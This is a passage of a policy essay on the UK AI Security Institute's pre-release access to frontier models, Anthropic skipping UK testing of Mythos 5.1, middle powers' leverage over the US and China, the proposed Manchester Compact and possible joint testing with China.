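Britain has no frontier developer, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the strongest government evaluator in the world. By 2024, AISI had tested several models before release and begun joint work with its American counterpart. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that by October 2025 both institutes were helping Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards, and that the developers had given them deep access to their systems. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

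This expertise didn't get Britain exempted from the June order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get early access. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only government reviewing frontier models.

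| Model | When it came out | Early access for Britain's institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, to test safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

OpenAI kept sharing its models throughout. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the British government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House also dropped its demand that it review new models before Britain does. By December, AISI had reported on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

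The institute kept its access, with one known gap, but that access is a favour that people in San Francisco and Washington can withdraw. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". According to The Next Web's summary of the argument, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the Mythos 5.1 decision set a worrying precedent, partly because the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

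Brundage's point also explains why the institute may keep its access. Developers get skilled testing at no charge, and American officials get a partner that can do things CAISI can't. Both would lose a little by cutting Britain off, which gives Britain a weak guarantee, but a better one than most importers have. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Britain could do that for models sold in the country, though a developer might respond by launching there later.

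### Whether middle powers can press the leaders

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk hope that middle powers can do more than test models. The United States and China build the most dangerous models, but other countries could press them to be more cautious by regulating access to their markets, proposing treaties or threatening to withhold supplies. In September, Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence.

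Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that this strategy has failed and now does harm. Leicht thinks the EU's AI Act works only while it isn't burdensome, because developers that object to a rule can ask the US government to intervene. The UN can't force a great power to act against its will. Regulating foreign companies through access to a market also works best the first time, when few politicians are paying attention. AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind its companies.

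Leicht argues that the harm occurs in two places. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European regulation. In middle powers, advocates lose influence because they ask governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause when those governments are worried about their own economies. Leicht cites a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, which sets out what forcing the superpowers to stop would take, including middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Any member of the group would gain a lot by defecting, and it is hard to imagine Canada or Japan signing up.

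Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers defend themselves instead, by preparing for AI-assisted attacks, protecting people whose work AI replaces and keeping international relations stable. Some of this is hard to dispute, since South Korean banks need better defences whatever the US government does, and the South Korean government can pay for them without another country's permission.

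The claim that pressure has failed is less certain. The Commission's first requests for information and its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are more enforcement than Leicht expected. But Brussels hasn't yet imposed anything expensive on an American developer, and Leicht predicts it would lose if it tried. The first time a developer refuses to make a change the Commission orders, the outcome should show whether the EU has real influence.

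Leicht's criticism also applies less to joint testing than to treaties. Testing gives a government information it needs for its own defence, so it doesn't have to choose between national and global interests. Testing can also influence development. Britain's institute has helped American companies find weaknesses in their safeguards, and the companies accepted the help because it was useful to them. But this influence is small, and it won't persuade a developer to give up a model it badly wants to sell.

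### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants something more ambitious. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it builds its successors with little human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders had written to Burnham the day before, saying there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

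Burnham has proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement that Britain hopes to reach while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The prime minister's office also says that AI should be put to beneficial use. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the leaders' summit will be in Manchester.

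If the G20 countries agreed that outside evaluators should see frontier models before release, the British institute would rely less on favours for access. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, which aren't in the network, but not Singapore, which ran much of the network's testing.

The United States is the main obstacle to joint testing. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that, ahead of the G20 summit in Miami this December, the United States planned to press member countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Britain could try to get around this by giving the testing to the existing network, which the United States already belongs to. American officials would probably notice, but Britain would find it easier to defend a body they helped to found than to create one they have said they oppose.

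*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), published a day later, reports that Burnham also used a UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. The partnership gives Beijing an obvious reason to doubt that Britain can be an honest broker. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the difficulties.

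Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids a quarrel with Washington but weakens the British case, because the government will be asking others to accept independent checks that it doesn't require at home. The most likely result in 2027 is a non-binding declaration like the one in Delhi, vague enough for both superpowers to endorse. It could still be useful if it included a specific promise about testing, such as a minimum number of days for outside evaluators to test each model before release.

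Days after the June order, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a different arrangement, an American-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The coalition would bring together the best models and the government with the most power over them, so its tests could matter more than the network's. But allies would have to trust Washington to keep sharing, and China would again be outside the group.

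### Testing with China

Chinese and Western governments cooperate on AI safety mostly by signing the same general declarations, and even that has been irregular. They haven't published any joint test. Relations over AI are also getting worse in some ways. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on coordinating over sensitive technologies and supply chains. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked the declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

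American, British and Japanese institutes already test Chinese models, because the weights are public. Chinese researchers do not have the weights of Claude or GPT-6 and can at most send those models prompts. A Chinese institute might reasonably ask why it should help with tests that can examine only Chinese models in full.

In a modest joint exercise, each side could download the same open model, run the same public tasks with the same settings and compare the results, much as Britain, Australia and the EU did in 2025. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model or a secret test. The exercise would show whether the two sides measure danger in the same way, which they need to know before either can trust a warning from the other. It couldn't cover biological weapons, because neither government is likely to give the other its questions on that subject.
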